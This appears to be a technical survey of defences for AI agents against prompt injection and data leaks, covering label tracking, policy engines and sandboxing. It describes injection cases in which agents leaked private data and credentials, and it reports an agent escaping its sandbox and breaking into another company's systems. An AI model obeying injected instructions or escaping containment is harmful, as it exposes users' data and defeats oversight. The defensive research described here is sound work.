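Variables sometimes let an agent finish a task that the researchers expected the rules to block. One bank task was to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the model the trusted amounts and dates but hid the untrusted descriptions in variables. The model judged a large payment suspicious from the amount alone, so the context stayed trusted and the password change went ahead.

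These tests have a large gap on leaks, because Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data and relied on the rules to protect confidential data. Agent Framework's automatic hiding also applies to untrusted content. The figures therefore show how hiding data helps an agent that might meet an injection, but not how much work the agent could do if the software also hid private records. The researchers also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them.

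FIDES's formal guarantee covers explicit flows, in which secret data ends up in an output, but not implicit flows, in which a secret only influences what the agent does. Suppose an agent reads a patient's record and then sends one of two public leaflets, on diabetes or on asthma, to an address the whole family uses. A rule that checks only the leaflet's label will let it through, but the choice of leaflet reveals the diagnosis.

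Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean banning nearly every public action once the agent has read anything secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) raises concerns about this compromise, since an agent can easily turn data into choices, and such leaks can be efficient.

### Carrying over only the labels that mattered

RTBAS, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, builds on the observation that a response usually depends on only part of the conversation. Before the model writes its next message or tool call, a screener picks out the passages in the context that seem relevant. The software joins their labels into a working label and masks every passage whose label is stricter than that. The model then writes from what is left.

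In the clinic example, a good screener would find that the website notice depends only on the published opening hours. The working label would be "everyone", the software would mask the record and the staffing note, and the agent could publish the notice.

Because of the masking, data keeps its label even when the screener selects the wrong passages. If the screener leaves out a passage with a stricter label, the model can't see it and may fail at the task. If it selects too much, the working label becomes too strict, and the system prompts the user to confirm a harmless call.

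Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that receives the context with numbered passages and lists those that matter. The other uses attention scores from a small open model, which indicate how much each part of the input affected the output. In 2025, they tested both on AgentDojo's original 629 attack cases, with GPT-4o as the agent, and skipped any call that would have needed confirmation.

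RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its rules. With the language-model screener, task success fell by less than 1% under attack and by 10% without an attack. With the attention screener, it fell by 3% and 7.4%. The Slack tasks were again the hardest, with success rates of 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with the attention screener, since many of them involve acting on the contents of an untrusted website. RTBAS failed to track one injection because it was in user-written text that the researchers had labelled as trusted.

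They also tested for accidental leaks, which FIDES's evaluation did not do separately. They wrote 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking cases with private data in the context and decided by hand which tool calls should need the user's confirmation. A system that always asks did so unnecessarily in 29.7% of cases, compared with 8.1% with the language-model screener and 16.2% with the attention screener. Each screener missed a needed confirmation in 10.8% of cases. Because of the masking, a miss should usually mean that the agent went ahead without data it needed, not that it leaked data.

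The screeners were less accurate at identifying exactly which kinds of private data a call involved. The language model got the full set right for about 70% of calls. The attention method did so for about 57%, hardly better than the 56.7% that would have been right by assuming every call involved all the private data. Screening also roughly doubled the time and cost of a run.

### Keeping labels from one request to the next

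The agents described so far drop their labels when a task ends, but an agent that remembers earlier work needs to keep them. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker has put a false account number in the invoice, the number does no harm until Tuesday, when an agent without stored labels would have no record that it came from an untrusted source.

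The SPA system fixes its plan in advance, as CaMeL does, and checks the labels for the whole plan before it runs any tool. After a successful request, it saves each result's value and label with a description of the value. When the next request arrives, the planning model receives only the descriptions of saved values. If the new plan uses a saved value, SPA retrieves it with its original label.

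SPA also handles some of the implicit flows that FIDES leaves out. Suppose a plan sends leaflet A if a record mentions diabetes and leaflet B otherwise. Both branches take on the record's label, so sending either leaflet counts as using confidential data, even though the leaflets themselves are public. SPA can do this because the whole plan is written in a small, restricted language that lets software find every condition a step depends on.

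To test memory across requests, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into a conversation of two to five requests. They ran GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, with and without the label checks.

| SPA configuration | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests, with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
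| Several requests, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all the attacks, so the label checks could prevent few others, but they cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. In the single-request test, SPA rejected about 53% of plans, usually because they would have passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that accepts only trusted input. In the longer conversations, two of the attack successes counted against the checked version came from runs in which SPA had already rejected the plan.

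When an earlier request had saved the needed result in memory, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. Even when Girrens and Wang let the planning model read the saved values, attack success rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. They attribute this to their attack, which wasn't designed to take effect in a later request. The test therefore provides little evidence about delayed attacks, which are the main reason to keep labels between requests.

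### Estimating what an output depends on

All these systems hide data, mask it or plan without it because no method yet establishes which inputs a model's output depends on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out three research directions.

One approach is for software to remove or change a passage, run the model again, and see how its actions differ. This can take many runs. An earlier method by Siddiqui and colleagues looks for a smaller set of inputs that yields a similar response. Zhong and colleagues estimate that it needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels. Another approach is to study the model's internal workings closely enough to describe them as an algorithm, which software could then track like any other program.

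The remaining proposal is to use graded labels, which record how much information an output carries about each source rather than only whether it might carry any. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), for example, a label names the data's source and includes a confidence score between 0 and 1.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the flow in bits. A model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers before processing it. GIF estimates how far small random changes, *U*, to the numbers for one passage would shift the probabilities for the model's next word, *Y*. The measure is the mutual information *I*(*U*; *Y*), which is zero exactly when the next word is independent of the changes.

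In one example, an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. Of the flow into the recommendation, GIF attributes 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's real hiring criteria and 16 to the rest.

The exact quantity is too expensive to compute, so GIF uses an estimate:

GIF = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

Here τ is the size of the random changes, and each λᵢ is the model's sensitivity to changes in one direction. Štorek and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that the true flow is at most this estimate plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The guarantee therefore covers only tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt, whereas a privacy rule depends on whether the output would have been different if the patient had had another diagnosis.

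The researchers tested how well the scores separate runs that broke a security or privacy rule from runs that didn't, where a result of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the 50 highest-scoring words or word parts in each run, GIF's results on AgentDojo's injections ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, depending on which of six models ran the agent. GIF usually did better than RTBAS's attention method, but with one model it got 0.80 and RTBAS's method got 0.94. GIF's results were lower on AgentDAM, a benchmark of privacy leaks by agents that use websites, ranging from 0.61 to 0.84.

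## How labels decide whether a tool call goes ahead

Labels prevent leaks only if software checks them before the agent acts. When the model requests a tool call, the policy engine checks the call's labels against the conditions in the tool's policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person for a decision. An instruction hidden in an email can change what the model requests, but the engine still applies the same policy.

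### The check and its two rules

The engine checks the context label and the label on each argument, such as the recipient or the message text. A policy sets the strictest label it will accept in each position. In a slightly simplified form of the notation in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the call meets the policy if

ℓ₀ ⊑ π₀ and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*

Here ℓ₀ is the context label, ℓᵢ is the label on argument *i*, and the π values are the policy's limits. The check fails if any comparison fails.

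Two rules cover most practical cases. Under the trusted-action rule, a call may go ahead only if the agent chose it in a trusted context. This prevents untrusted data from causing a consequential action, such as making a payment or deleting a file. Under the permitted-flow rule, the agent may send data only if every recipient is on the data's reader list. The clinic's ticket fails this rule because the IT desk isn't on the reader list for the patient's record, which contains only the receptionist, nurse and doctor.

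Harmless calls need no check. Consequential calls must meet the trusted-action rule, except that a tool that sends data can meet either of the two rules. Requiring only one rule for these tools affects whether accidental leaks are blocked.

Even a call that only reads can leak data, since a web search reveals the search terms to the search company. Microsoft suggests basing simple policies for such calls on the properties that MCP tools already declare. A read-only tool that deals with a closed system could always run, while one that reaches outside sources could run only if all its arguments are public. Microsoft also suggests treating links in an agent's answer as public channels when they lead to unapproved sites, because displaying a link can send data to the site's owner.

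### A policy for posting to a team channel

Microsoft published a sample policy for a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel. The policy is written in Rego, a language for access rules, and a server can supply it along with its list of tools. The engine works through three steps:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the call.
2. Otherwise, look up the channel's members and remove everyone on the message's reader list. If nobody is left, allow the call.
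3. If anyone is left, ask the user, and identify the people who would gain access.

Suppose Alex's agent has read email from outside the company, so its context is untrusted. It then drafts a message that only Alex and Priya may read. The agent can post the message without asking to a channel with just those two members. If Marco is in the channel too, the engine subtracts the permitted readers from the channel's members, {Alex, Priya, Marco} − {Alex, Priya} = {Marco}, and asks Alex before posting because Marco isn't permitted to read the message.

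The engine looks up the members when the agent tries to post, so the check covers anyone who has joined since the agent started work. The sample identifies people by long user IDs, which a finished product would need to replace with names.

### When a public issue meets a private repository

The GitHub attack shows why a check must cover the history of a run as well as the call itself. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app, about the open issues in a public repository. The agent followed an attacker's instructions in one of the issues and put private details, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, into a proposed change that anyone could read.

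Every tool worked as intended, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by repairing its server. By default, users must confirm each tool call in the app, but many choose "Always Allow".

Microsoft walks through a similar attack on an agent that sorts issues and can also read files and post comments. The labels change as follows:

| Step | Label on the new data | Context label afterwards | Decision |
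|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allow |
| Read a private file | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allow |
| Post a public comment | – | Untrusted, private | Block, or ask the user |

The comment tool accepts nothing stricter than "public", so the last call fails. The second call can go ahead because reading a private file reveals nothing to outsiders, and the agent may need the file to explain a bug to its user. The file-writing tool's policy rejects any untrusted context, so once the agent had read the issue, the engine would block it from overwriting a file.

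Invariant Labs proposed a rule that needs no labels: an agent that has used one repository can't use another in the same session. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but it also stops an agent from comparing two public repositories. It covers only the repository tools on its list, so the agent could still email private code. GitHub (2025) later added a "lockdown mode" that restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories. That setting keeps out many attackers' instructions but doesn't check where private data goes.

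Labels also work only if the agent acts on them. GitHub's MCP server attaches labels but leaves enforcement to a separate service, according to the documentation on pkg.go.dev. In June 2026, the experimental feature in GitHub Copilot CLI enforced policies for only some of that server's tools and for no other MCP servers.

### Releasing data on purpose

Sometimes a user wants to share data more widely than its label allows. For example, Priya may decide that Marco should see the sales figures early. Security engineers call this deliberate release declassification. Without it, people would have to do much ordinary sharing themselves instead of leaving it to the agent.

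An attacker might trigger the release. If the agent has read only trusted data, a request to send the figures to Marco presumably reflects what the user wants. Once the agent has read untrusted text, the software can't determine whether the request came from the user or from a hidden instruction. A system with robust declassification therefore allows the agent to release data on its own only in a trusted context. The Teams policy does this in its first step, and in an untrusted context it leaves the decision to a person.

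A policy that allows a call when either rule is met protects against attackers but not against careless agents. If clinic staff wrote everything the agent has read, its context is trusted, so the policy will let it put the patient's symptom in the IT ticket. To prevent such mistakes, the clinic would have to apply the permitted-flow rule in trusted contexts too, which would lead to more requests for approval.

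*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter design for long-running agents. When sensitive data needs special permission to leave, a person approves one exact message to one recipient. The agent can use the approval only once, and it expires at a deadline or if the message, its sources or their labels change. The original data keeps its label, so the next message needs its own approval. In tests on 33 tasks, Zhang counted no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119, although tests of this size can't rule out rare failures.

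### How many approvals an agent needs

Each call that fails its policy either stops the work or interrupts someone. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* proposes two ways to measure these interruptions. The human-in-the-loop load, or approval load, is the total number of calls that needed approval in the tasks the agent completed. TCR@*k* is the task completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task:

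TCR@*k* = tasks completed with *k* approvals or fewer ÷ all tasks

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes four without approval and three with one approval each, and it fails the rest. Its approval load is 3, its TCR@0 is 40% and its TCR@1 is 70%.

These measures make label systems look better than task completion alone does. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES by comparing an agent that got no human help with an undefended agent that never had to ask the user. Many real products ask the user before every consequential action, so their agents can complete few tasks alone.

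The researchers ran four agents five times each on AgentDojo, without attacks, and assumed a person would approve every call in a successful run. The first agent in the table needed approval for every consequential action, while the others needed it only when a call failed its policy.

| Model | Agent | Approval load | Completed alone | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No labels | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
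| GPT-5 | Context label only | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | No labels | 59.4 | 28.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | Context label only | 39.4 | 38.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 7.8 | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | PRUDENTIA | 23.8 | 42.5% | 61.4% |

PRUDENTIA enforces the same policies as FIDES but gives them to its planning model in advance, so the model can look for a route that needs no approval. This cut the approval load from 41.3 to 7.3 with GPT-5 and from 36.8 to 19.2 with o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model.

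With GPT-4o, however, FIDES had a lower approval load, partly because FIDES completed fewer tasks and the measure ignores approvals in failed tasks. But FIDES also completed more tasks alone, so knowing the policies didn't make GPT-4o more independent.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which means marking it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. The user needs to read the email carefully first, because endorsing it also marks any hidden instructions in it as trusted.

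The researchers did not let PRUDENTIA request a similar blanket release of private data. They preferred to have the user approve individual calls, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost 1.9 to 2.5 times as much to run as FIDES, depending on the AgentDojo setting. Its benefit depends on the task. On WASP, a test of agents that use websites, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals, but the user's tasks were only to comment or upvote, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to choose its next step.

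### Permission for each disclosure

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that has no integrity labels and treats every input as potentially hostile, including the user's own prompt. The agent can send a private item only if the user has already given permission for that item to go to that recipient. The company that hosts the model also counts as a recipient.

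Suppose a user wants to check in for a flight. The prompt refers to "my passport number" without giving the number, which GAAP keeps in a database under that name. The model writes a plan in a simple programming language, and GAAP tracks which private items could affect each call, including through the plan's if-then conditions. Before the plan sends the passport number to the airline, GAAP checks for a saved permission. If there isn't one, it asks the user and saves the answer, unless the user allows the disclosure just once.

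GAAP also logs disclosures. If the user later asks the agent to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP uses the log to determine that the confirmation may contain the passport number. It can then check whether the friend is allowed to receive that number, even though the number came back from an outside service.

GAAP needs a short description of each tool, covering who receives the data and which items the tool may return. With descriptions of the file and email tools, it can request the user's permission to send one file to one address. Otherwise, it would have to request permission to share all files with everyone reachable by email.

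Stanley and colleagues tried seven kinds of prompt injection on 20 tasks. All seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an undefended agent, and none succeeded against GAAP. Five succeeded on some tasks against an agent with a second model as judge, and five against Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes the policy.

GAAP completed two fewer of the same 20 tasks than the undefended agent. Its completion rate was similar to the undefended agent's on AgentDojo and 10% lower on AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks. The researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure in these two benchmarks, so the results reflect the effect of GAAP's planning method but not of user refusals. Across both benchmarks, GAAP cost 2.9 times as much to run as the undefended agent and took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28.

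The number of questions depends on how often the user's work repeats. Over 100 tasks, GAAP averaged 1.5 questions per task with saved permissions and 3.8 without them, while Conseca averaged 0.2. Eighty of the tasks were variations on the other 20, so saved answers probably helped more than they would in varied work. One early task in GAAP required 57 questions without saved permissions and 7 with them.

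Saved permissions cover a recipient but not a purpose. If a user has let an airline receive a passport number, an injected instruction could make the agent send it to that airline again. GAAP guarantees that no new recipient gets the number without permission.

### Fixed rules or a second model

A simpler way to check a call is to have a second model read it and judge whether it is safe. This judge needs only general instructions, without labels or a separate policy for each tool, so a developer can add one quickly. It can also consider meaning, such as whether the clinic's ticket mentions the symptom.

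But judges make mistakes, and an attacker's text may mislead the judge as well as the agent. Judges may also lack the information they need to decide. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested this with a tax rule that allows people to deduct only 50% of meal expenses. An agent's database command copied receipts into a table of business expenses. DAPLab gave two leading models the rule, the command and its results, and asked them whether the command broke the rule.

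DAPLab tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus on ten commands at each of several settings for reasoning effort. Half of the commands obeyed the rule and half broke it. Neither model got more than 50% right. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus, but only because it rejected every command, which guarantees a score of 50% on such a test.

A fixed rule can check the expense against the receipt it came from. DAPLab's software applies the rule as part of running the command, and removes the expense if the receipt is for a meal and the deduction is over 50%. In a separate speed test, the software added about 0.1 milliseconds to a 100-millisecond command, whereas a model's judgement took seconds.

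The tax experiment is weak evidence against judges in general. It covered one rule and ten commands per setting, and DAPLab develops the competing method. The models also couldn't see which expenses came from which receipts, and might have done better if they could.

*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) reports a test from the same research group in which a judge did much better. Records could move only between certain stages. For example, a purchase order could go from "created" to "approved". GPT-5.2 received a description of the permitted moves and judged 1,000 proposed updates, 30% of them invalid. Both GPT-5.2 and the fixed rule judged every update correctly, but GPT-5.2 took about 100 times as long. A judge can therefore be reliable when the prompt contains everything it needs, though this test included no text from an attacker.

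In *Environment Steering* (2026), Summers, Raghunath and colleagues applied such rules to agents' tool calls. They tested their system and nine other defences on AgentDyn with Qwen3 235B. With their system, the agent completed 61% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. The other defences either let many attacks through or left the agent unable to complete many tasks.

Task success depended heavily on how the system responded to a blocked call. Ending the run at the first violation reduced task success by 36.2% compared with having no defence. Letting the agent continue with a generic warning reduced it by 10.5%. When the message explained which condition had failed and where to find acceptable data, task success rose by 6.5%. Almost no attacks succeeded in any of these versions, so the more detailed message helped the agent without weakening the protection.

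These results relied on rules that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each benchmark task, using examples the researchers had corrected by hand. Some rules were too strict and blocked safe actions by Kimi K2.5 on AgentDojo. Preparing rules for each task would be harder for an organisation whose agents handle unpredictable requests, and a missing rule could allow a leak.

The system also relied on model judgement. Some AgentDyn attacks put hidden instructions in the same document as information the agent needed, so a rule about the data's source couldn't separate them. Summers and colleagues had a model check the text for instructions aimed at the agent. In another benchmark, a model checked whether a file contained a password-like key before the agent could publish the file. Rules determined when these checks ran and what happened afterwards, but the model's answers could still be wrong.

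In *Agent libOS*, Zhang limits the damage from such errors by letting a model flag a request for human review or stop the software from approving it automatically, but not supply a missing permission. If the model overlooks a dangerous request, the fixed rules still apply.

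## What sandboxed execution keeps out of reach

Many agents have a tool that runs any command the model writes, and a policy engine can check only the wording of that command. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends a sandbox enforced by the operating system, which blocks forbidden file access and network connections no matter which program attempts them.

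### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox's configuration lists the folders that code can read and the ones it can change. The sandbox usually also hides the machine's other running programs. It either blocks all network connections or forces them through a proxy, a program that passes on only permitted requests.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, explains that without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out any private file it can read, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

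Credentials, such as passwords and API keys, need separate attention because programs often inherit them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes add-on packages of instructions and scripts that often run directly on the user's computer. There they can read stored credential files and any keys in the environment variables, which are settings that one program passes to the programs it starts. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's start-up file contained 12 API keys, and another kept all its credentials in a file that every program on the machine could read.

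### How the main types differ

To open a file or use the network, a program sends a request called a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The main types of sandbox differ in which kernel handles system calls from the agent's code.

A process sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, runs chosen programs on the computer's own kernel under extra rules. A container gives a group of programs its own view of files, processes and the network, but it usually relies on the host's kernel too. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single flaw in that kernel is enough for code to escape.

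gVisor puts an intermediate kernel between the container and the host. This is an ordinary program that receives the system calls and handles most of them itself, so an attacker would have to break gVisor first and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. A virtual machine goes further by running a complete kernel of its own on simulated hardware. The software that runs virtual machines is called a hypervisor.

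Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the options as follows:

| Type | Kernel that handles system calls | Strength of isolation | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Host's | Good | Very low |
| Ordinary container | Host's | Depends on the set-up | Low |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor's, for most calls | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | Its own | Excellent if set up correctly | High |

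The overhead depends on the work. According to the same guide, gVisor doesn't slow down pure computation, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can take 10 to 200 times as long. Firecracker, which runs stripped-down virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds.

These delays are often small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Maiti found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while each model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. The delays matter more when an agent runs many tiny programs, each in a fresh sandbox. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that the overhead of setting up a container or small virtual machine can be disproportionate for a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds.

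A stronger kernel boundary protects less against leaks than the ratings might suggest. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes the boundary between the sandbox and the host computer from the boundary between the sandbox and the outside network. The first protects the host's other files and programs, and a separate kernel strengthens it. The second protects the data inside the sandbox. A virtual machine with open internet access can send out the files inside it as easily as a process sandbox can, so for those files the choice of folders and network rules matters more than the choice of kernel.

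A sandbox keeps data out of reach only while the code stays inside it. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that, without instructions to do so, found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and the local network, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The strength of the boundary matters a great deal for an agent with that level of skill.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's account from May 2026 covers three products, each with a different type of sandbox. Claude.ai is a chat service that can also run code. Claude Code is an agent for programmers, and Claude Cowork does general office work on a user's desktop.

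| Product | Sandbox | What the agent's code can reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Container with gVisor on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files for that session | Container start-up; no access to the user's files |
| Claude Code | Seatbelt or bubblewrap on the user's computer | Most files for reading, the workspace for writing | Little delay; the user must understand commands |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The chosen workspace folder and Claude's settings folder | Starting a full virtual machine |

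Claude.ai's code has the least to leak because its files last for one session and none of the user's own folders are present. For the same reasons, it can't work on a project in place or keep a workspace for the next day. Discarding the files also avoids a problem NVIDIA warns about in long-lived sandboxes, which collect cached credentials and material from earlier projects that a later attack could reach.

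Claude Code has to run on the programmer's own computer to be useful. Its sandbox lets commands write inside the workspace and blocks the network by default. Anthropic gives the local workspace as the extent of possible damage, which describes what a command can change better than what it can read. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, commands can read almost the entire computer by default, including credential files. The user has to list the files to hide, because there is no built-in list.

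Anthropic chose a stricter design for Cowork because most of its users aren't programmers and can't be expected to judge a shell command. Its virtual machine contains the workspace folder the user picked and Claude's settings folder, and the rest of the host's files are invisible from inside. The software can make a folder read-only, allow all changes, or allow changes other than deletions. Credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords. The isolation also kept out the software that companies use to monitor their computers.

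Across the three products, Anthropic found the standard components dependable, including gVisor and the hypervisors. But a proxy it had written itself failed, letting an agent upload a user's files through an approved address.

### Secrets that never enter the sandbox

A command run in a sandbox can't send a secret that the sandbox doesn't contain. This is the strongest protection a sandbox offers against leaks, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions or on the network rules being right. But an agent often needs a credential to do its work.

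Engineers keep keys out of the sandbox with a host mediator, usually a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent's code sends a request without a key. The mediator checks where the request is going, adds the key and forwards it, then passes the response back. In the clinic, the mediator would hold the password for the IT ticket system, so the agent could file tickets without having it.

Anthropic uses this design for git when Claude Code runs in the cloud. The sandbox contains a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks the contents of the request, including whether the agent is sending code to the permitted branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its automated workflows, with the agent in one container and the credentials for MCP servers and the model in others. OpenAI's cloud version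 of Codex, its coding agent, instead makes secrets available while it installs the project's dependencies and removes them before the agent starts work.

Some programs won't run properly unless they find a key. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) gives them a placeholder in the virtual machine. The machine has no network card, so all its traffic passes through a proxy on the host. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only in one field of a request and only for the sites that key belongs to. It blocks the placeholder or the key anywhere else in traffic it can read, and removes the key from any replies that contain it. Claude Code has an optional feature that works in much the same way. To make the replacement, the proxy has to decrypt the agent's web traffic, which takes extra setup.

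In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a key stays out of reach. They ran 16 checks from inside the sandbox of a product made by their own company, Corvic. They searched environment variables and common credential locations, and contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive, to see whether the key was being sent to the wrong places. None of the checks found the key. An authenticated request to GitHub still worked, so a broken connection doesn't explain the results.

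A second connection failed because the product put the key in the wrong part of the request. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't use the service. The test is fair evidence that the design works as intended. However, it was small, and Kenney and colleagues didn't try harder cases such as a site that redirects the request elsewhere, so it is weak evidence of how the design would hold up against a determined attacker.

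*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it from another computer, often long after the run has ended. If a mediator holds the key outside the sandbox, an attacker who takes over the agent can use the connection during the run but can't obtain the key.

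During the run, the agent can still do everything the key permits, including opening every private repository if the key allows it. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend narrow permissions and a separate check on each action.

The method also works only for secrets the model doesn't need to know. An agent can file a ticket without learning the password, but it can't find out why a patient's payment failed without reading some of the patient's record. The nearest equivalent for such data is to hide parts of it in variables, as FIDES does with untrusted text.

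### The phishing exercise

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's staff with an email that looked like an ordinary request for help and contained a prompt to run in Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine set-up work, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee who received the email ran the prompt. Anthropic then tried the same prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times.

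The model's judgement failed because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic's defences in the model check for actions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had apparently asked for this action. According to Anthropic, a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. Integrity labels in a system like FIDES wouldn't have helped either, because such a system treats the user's request as trusted.

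File and network limits apply no matter who wrote the instruction. The agent can't read the credentials if the sandbox excludes their folder, and even if it can read them, it can't send them to an outside address that the network rules block. Either limit would have prevented the leak, and Anthropic concludes that only such limits work in this situation.

This is inferred from how the limits work, since Anthropic doesn't report repeating the 25 attempts with them in place. The result would also have depended on the settings. Under the defaults in Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command could still have read the credentials. When it tried to contact the unfamiliar address, Claude Code would normally have asked the user for permission, and this user had already been persuaded to trust the prompt. A stricter setting refuses unlisted addresses without asking.

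The figure of 24 in 25 measures how reliably one prompt worked after somebody ran it, not how often employees fall for such emails.

### Fewer requests for permission

Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code asked the user to approve nearly every command and file change. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Users who review commands this way may miss one that leaks data.

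With the sandbox on, commands can run without approval as long as they stay within its limits, and the user is asked for permission when a command tries to go beyond them. In Anthropic's internal use, permission requests fell by 84%. A larger share of the remaining requests should concern something that matters for leaks, such as a connection to a new site.

Anthropic counted the requests but did not measure whether people read the remaining ones more carefully or whether fewer leaks occurred. The result also comes from the company's own staff, who may work differently from its customers.

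Some of the saved effort goes into maintaining the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. In a survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came largely from his own professional and university networks, so the figure is only rough evidence that many people run agents without a sandbox.

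### Data and tools the boundary doesn't cover

A sandbox can't protect the data inside it from the code that runs there. If a user puts a folder of contracts in the sandbox for the agent to summarise, the agent's code can read every contract. Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code warns that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

Making a folder read-only doesn't prevent leaks, because a leak requires only reading. Project folders often contain things their owners have forgotten, such as database passwords in settings files. When Ghosh's system copies a project into the virtual machine, it leaves out files with names typical of credentials. This keeps out many forgotten keys but wouldn't exclude a spreadsheet of patient data.

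The company that hosts the model also receives whatever files the model reads, with or without a sandbox. GAAP's permission checks cover this transfer.

Data can also leak through tools that run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages, MCP servers on the user's computer, or hooks, which are commands the software runs automatically at set moments. These follow separate permission rules or have the user's full access, so the agent may still be able to read a folder that shell commands can't.

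The order of startup steps can leave a similar gap. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read and acted on settings in a project folder from someone else as it started up. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the software wait for the user's decision.

NVIDIA recommends putting the whole application in one sandbox, together with its hooks and local MCP servers. Anthropic gives similar advice for agents that work unattended. This confines the parts that run on the user's own machine. A sandbox can also control whether the agent contacts a remote service, but not what that service does with the data afterwards.

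Because a sandbox doesn't track what data means, it also can't stop a leak between two places the agent needs to access. Suppose the clinic's agent runs a script that reads the billing folder and files a ticket with the IT desk. The sandbox has to allow access to both the folder and the ticket system, so it won't stop the script from copying the patient's symptom into the ticket.

### Why Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine

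The first version of Cowork ran everything, including the agent loop, inside the virtual machine, so no part of the system could exempt a command from isolation. In Claude Code, by contrast, a program outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies, and a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user can lead it to run a command without protection.

The design made Cowork unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, because the agent couldn't start either. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host computer and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, the agent can still answer the user and help find the fault.

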